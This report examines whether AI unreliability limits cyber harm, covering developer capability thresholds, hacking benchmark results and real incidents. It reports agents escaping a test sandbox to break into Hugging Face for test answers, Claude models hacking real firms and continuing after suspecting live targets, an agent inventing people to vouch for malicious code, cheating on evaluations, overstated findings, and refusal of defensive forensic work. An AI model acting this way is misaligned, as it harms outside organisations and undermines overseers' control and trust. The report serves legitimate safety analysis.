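An agent can also exceed its authority without planning to escape control, by persisting with a task it can't complete. Bouke examined 22 published incidents in which agents acted, or tried to act, outside the limits their operators had set. In at least six, the task could not be completed within those limits, and in 13 the agent continued when it could have stopped. In 20, the agent's environment allowed the action to take effect. Published incidents probably overrepresent successes, because blocked actions are less likely to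 become news.

Suppose an agent is working on an impossible task, and at each attempt it has a 1% chance of breaking its limits and a 4% chance of giving up safely. It has a 20% chance of eventually breaking them (1 ÷ (1 + 4)). If it never gives up and nobody stops it, it will eventually break them. Teaching agents to stop when they are stuck can therefore reduce the danger even if they become no better at the work.

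### What human helpers add

A person working with an AI can choose the goal, divide up the work, and notice and fix failed steps, but the argument about long, dependable work is usually based on an AI working alone. If an AI gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time, it completes all ten about 11% of the time. This rises to about 35% if a person fixes half of its mistakes, and to about 60% if they fix three-quarters.

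Legitimate users already supervise their agents closely. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a study by Pan and colleagues (2026) in which 68% of agents in commercial use ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The essay presents this as evidence of how little people can delegate to AI, but criminals could supervise their agents just as closely.

How well a person can compensate for an AI system's mistakes depends on whether they can recognise them. An expert can discard bad suggestions quickly, while a beginner may follow a wrong instruction because it sounds plausible. Unreliability should therefore hold beginners back most in fields where mistakes are hard to see, and less in programming, where running the code exposes many mistakes even to people without expertise.

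Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, distinguishes between these kinds of user. One of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. Another covers models that could replace a rare specialist for a well-funded team trying to develop something new. A model can meet either threshold without being able to complete the project alone.

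### When the mistakes are the harm

An AI system's unreliability can also cause harm that nobody intends, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's live database. Less reliable systems are more likely to cause this kind of harm, so the argument that unreliable systems are harmless does not apply to it.

Rabanser and colleagues treat the severity of failures as one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability. *AI's Reliability Gap* reports that they found medium- or high-severity violations in 6% of GPT-5.5's tasks and 12% of Claude Opus 4.7's, including unauthorised actions and failures to protect personal data. The tests were simulations and both models have since been replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

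Better models do not necessarily cause less total harm through their mistakes. If a new model makes half as many serious mistakes per task but people use it for four times as many tasks, the number of serious mistakes doubles. People may also give a better model access to more important systems, where each mistake does more damage.

AI systems' mistakes can also help attackers. AI-written code often works but contains security flaws, which attackers can then use their own systems to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that attackers can also cause failures by placing instructions where an agent will read them. It says that no current technique can ensure the reliability that critical uses require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* attributes incidents with agents partly to immature safety practices, so better practices could prevent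 some of this harm even with current models.

### How developers set capability thresholds

Leading developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by assessing its capabilities. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

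OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new routes. The framework lists the ability to work autonomously over long periods as a separate subject for research, so a model does not have to be reliable on long projects to count as dangerous at hacking.

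OpenAI also acted before it was sure, pausing some internal work with Astra on 7 August when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. The pause applied to work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this evidence and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as signs of growing risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection, including isolated test environments, alignment tests and monitoring. If one fails, another may still stop the harm.

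Anthropic's policy accepts unreliability as limited evidence of safety. It recommends that developers make a strong case that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. While the risk is merely plausible, this case can rest largely on what the systems can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to include monitoring, restrictions on access, and evidence that the systems aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage.

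The policy's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which would require fairly dependable work. Or the pace of AI progress could double, plausibly because of automation, with signs of further acceleration to come. Unreliable assistants could be enough to produce that doubling. METR's estimate of a rough doubling isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic has met this second condition, because the policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

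Thresholds based on what a model can do are hard to test when the model rarely succeeds. If a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of its attempts, an evaluator who runs ten attempts will see no successes about 90% of the time. The evaluator would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and even then the result applies only to that task and those tools.

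Published safety tests rarely record enough to make this kind of calculation. Of the 102 evaluations that Bouke reviewed, 79 did not distinguish an agent that ran out of attempts from one that failed, and none reported everything needed to estimate how the danger grows with each further attempt.

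## What do hacking tests and real attacks show?

AI agents that make many mistakes have already broken into real companies. Their mistakes slowed one spying campaign and helped people stop some other attacks, but did little to protect systems that had weak passwords or that nobody was monitoring. By autumn 2026, the leading models could complete most short hacking exercises and many simulated break-ins. They were much less reliable at avoiding detection, and they still failed against the best-protected targets.

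### What a hacking test measures

In the simplest tests, such as capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to exploit a single weakness in a system to obtain a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Grading is easy because the model either obtains the text or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, sets these exercises at several levels. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

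A real attack links many steps across several machines, so AISI also builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished it in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

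Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%. Even so, an agent that finishes 32 steps 30% of the time must complete each step about 96% of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.3), including steps it gets right only after retrying.

Like METR, AISI measures tasks by how long they take human experts. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task models could complete at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then exceeded what AISI's tasks could measure. The longest takes experts only 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six that take eight hours or more on every attempt. On METR's broader collection of tasks, the length at which Mythos Preview would succeed 80%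 of the time was four hours.

Models had therefore become largely reliable at self-contained hacking problems with a clear result. AISI limited each attempt at these tasks to 2.5 million tokens. On the ranges it allowed 100 million, and models were still making progress at that limit, so attackers could probably raise their success rate by spending more.

However, cheating may have made some hacking scores too high. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest for searching the internet for solutions.

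### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release in April 2026, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. For example, an attacker might find a flaw by noticing that a website's invoice page accepts any file name, then exploit it by using the page to obtain a private file.

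The evidence of a jump in exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some people saw little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

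The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so more searching could explain much of the rise. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

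Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with several AI scanners. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. This comes partly from its skill at exploiting flaws, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. A model that can test suspected flaws this way can be wrong about many of them and still give its user a reliable list.

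In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a reader of the announcement who thought it "smells overhyped", but he also argues that AI doesn't have to be generally intelligent to cause harm.

### From test networks to defended ones

The security testing firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of tests. FrontierCyber uses current software and devices with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage attacks. The third set, shown in the last three rows of the table, covers narrower skills.

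| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra failed 140 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, but in others it found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date phone. The browser flaw would not be enough on its own to take over an ordinary browser. The database flaw could let an attacker run commands on a server. Such a flaw can affect everyone who runs the software, and the model's failures on other products do little to protect them.

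On CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios but averaged 59%. Epoch AI reports a June score of 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5.

Avoiding detection was the one skill that barely improved, and most hacking tests don't require it. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. Suppose an agent would finish The Last Ones 60% of the time. If defenders on a real network had a 5% chance of noticing and expelling it at each step, its chance of finishing all 32 steps would fall to about 12% (0.6 × 0.95³²). At 10% per step, it would fall to about 2%.

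AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI is now adding active defences to its ranges. Irregular considers GPT-6 Astra a meaningful risk to real systems, but found that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

### Making a model worse at hacking

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to limit the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model by removing hacking-related data from its training while keeping the data for general coding. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web reports that the previous model scored 33%, so the upgrade added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

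The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If the model has an 81% chance of succeeding at each task, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed 96% of the time, so someone who can retry would hardly notice the difference. If it has instead lost the ability to do a tenth of the tasks, retrying won't help with those. The overall score doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth.

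Moonshot also can't control who uses the model, because anyone can download it. Open-weight models still lag behind the leading models, which has so far delayed attackers who rely on them by months. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and US government testers found the earlier Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

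### A spying campaign with false findings

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. They targeted about 30 organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported 'AI-orchestrated cyber espionage' campaign using Claude* (2025). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* says that the attackers got into some important targets, including large technology companies and government agencies, but that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made up data.

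Anthropic considered these false results a significant barrier to using Claude for such attacks, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. The article adds that the attackers used familiar tools that defenders know how to protect against. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers doubted that AI had done 90% of the work.

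Unreliability probably slowed this campaign, because the hackers could not trust Claude's reports without checking them, but it did not prevent the break-ins. Attackers can check many claims quickly, for example by trying a supposedly stolen password, and they needed to break into only some of their 30 targets. The models involved are also more than a year old.

### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

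In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They used an internal software store as a message board to coordinate, and they looked for a way out, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) explains that they escaped through a flaw OpenAI hadn't known about. They then broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and software, to get the answers to the test.

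The agents ran their own code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data service. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security or otherwise affected their websites. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Union could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December.

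The agents' unreliability made little difference to whether this break-in happened, because hundreds of them could keep trying and share what they found. If one found a way out, the others could use it too. Detection mattered more than reliability. Hugging Face used its own AI models to detect the intrusion, and OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have led it to respond earlier.

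Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. Irregular, which ran the tests, had accidentally left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude was supposed to attack a fictional company but attacked a real one with the same name. In another, a model concluded that it was probably on the live internet but continued. A third model couldn't find its target and scanned about 9,000 others before breaking into one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Another bot from a top AI company escapes and hacks multiple firms* (2026).

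Mistakes helped cause the harm in these cases. A more reliable agent would have noticed that it was targeting the wrong company, or stopped when it couldn't find the right one. The real targets also had little more protection than a test network. Anthropic says Claude used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The earliest break-in was in April, but neither Anthropic nor the companies knew about any of the three until the review in July.

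AISI also had an incident that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

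In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, so the agent's failures clearly limited the damage in this case. But AISI says several attempts nearly succeeded, and that vigilant people stopped them where no technical barrier would have.

In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible without breaking the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs with sound instructions. Newer models aren't necessarily safer in this respect. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

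### The dispute over the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea. The next day, analysts saw no sign that the attackers had used AI, according to The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026).

Binance's own investigation found that the attackers had used one of its internal AI tools. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that the campaign began in June. In September, the attackers used a fake job interview to infect an employee's computer. On 20 October, they used that computer and the AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices, one of which had a permission they needed for the theft.

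In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that using the victim's own AI was new, but the other steps did not require a language model. In Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*, Binance's co-founder Changpeng Zhao says that AI tools can now search code for flaws far more thoroughly than people could. That may be true, but Binance's account of the theft mentions no such search.

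Other evidence of AI use is indirect. In *Cyber Heist*, Yaffe-Bellany and Volz quote the analytics firm Chainalysis, which took thousands of rapid transactions after the theft as a sign of automation, though ordinary software can also make transactions that quickly. The Miami Herald reports that another firm, TRM Labs, thinks hackers probably used AI in two cryptocurrency thefts in April, worth almost $600 million in total, because the attacks were much more sophisticated than earlier ones.

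There is no public evidence that AI's unreliability hindered the Binance attackers. People ran the campaign over several months and could correct mistakes. They also didn't need a high success rate. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, so human attackers failed nearly every time. The one success cost billions, even though Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

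### Results that affect encryption

RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only if nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. AI coding agents twice helped break the public record for factoring such numbers in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The record had stood at 829 binary digits (bits) since 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits with its agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 with Claude.

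The agents' unreliability made no difference to the result, because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips, so the standard estimate of the work needed to factor a number n still applies:

work ≈ exp(1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. Weis considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large collections of graphics chips. RSA keys today are usually 2048 bits long. Factoring a number of that size takes tens of billions of times as much work as the record, so these results don't endanger those keys.

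In November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist attack by quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, and the proofs passed Lean's checks, so mistakes in the model's earlier attempts don't affect them. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a much faster attack on certain structured lattice problems, but the attack needs a quantum computer.

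In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards based on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards. The Record reports that British officials have described separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. These led US officials to urge a faster switch, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

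### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can also search for flaws many times and discard the failures. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, says leading models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

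AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to search a copy of its research platform for faults. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Safeguards against misuse can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first asked Claude models for help, but they refused because the work resembled an attack. Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead, as BTPM reports.

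Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi told The National that AI has made finding weaknesses cheap, while fixing them "still runs at human speed". Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview become widely available, organisations will have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. AI can help write the repairs, but people will have to check them carefully, because even working AI-written code often contains security flaws.
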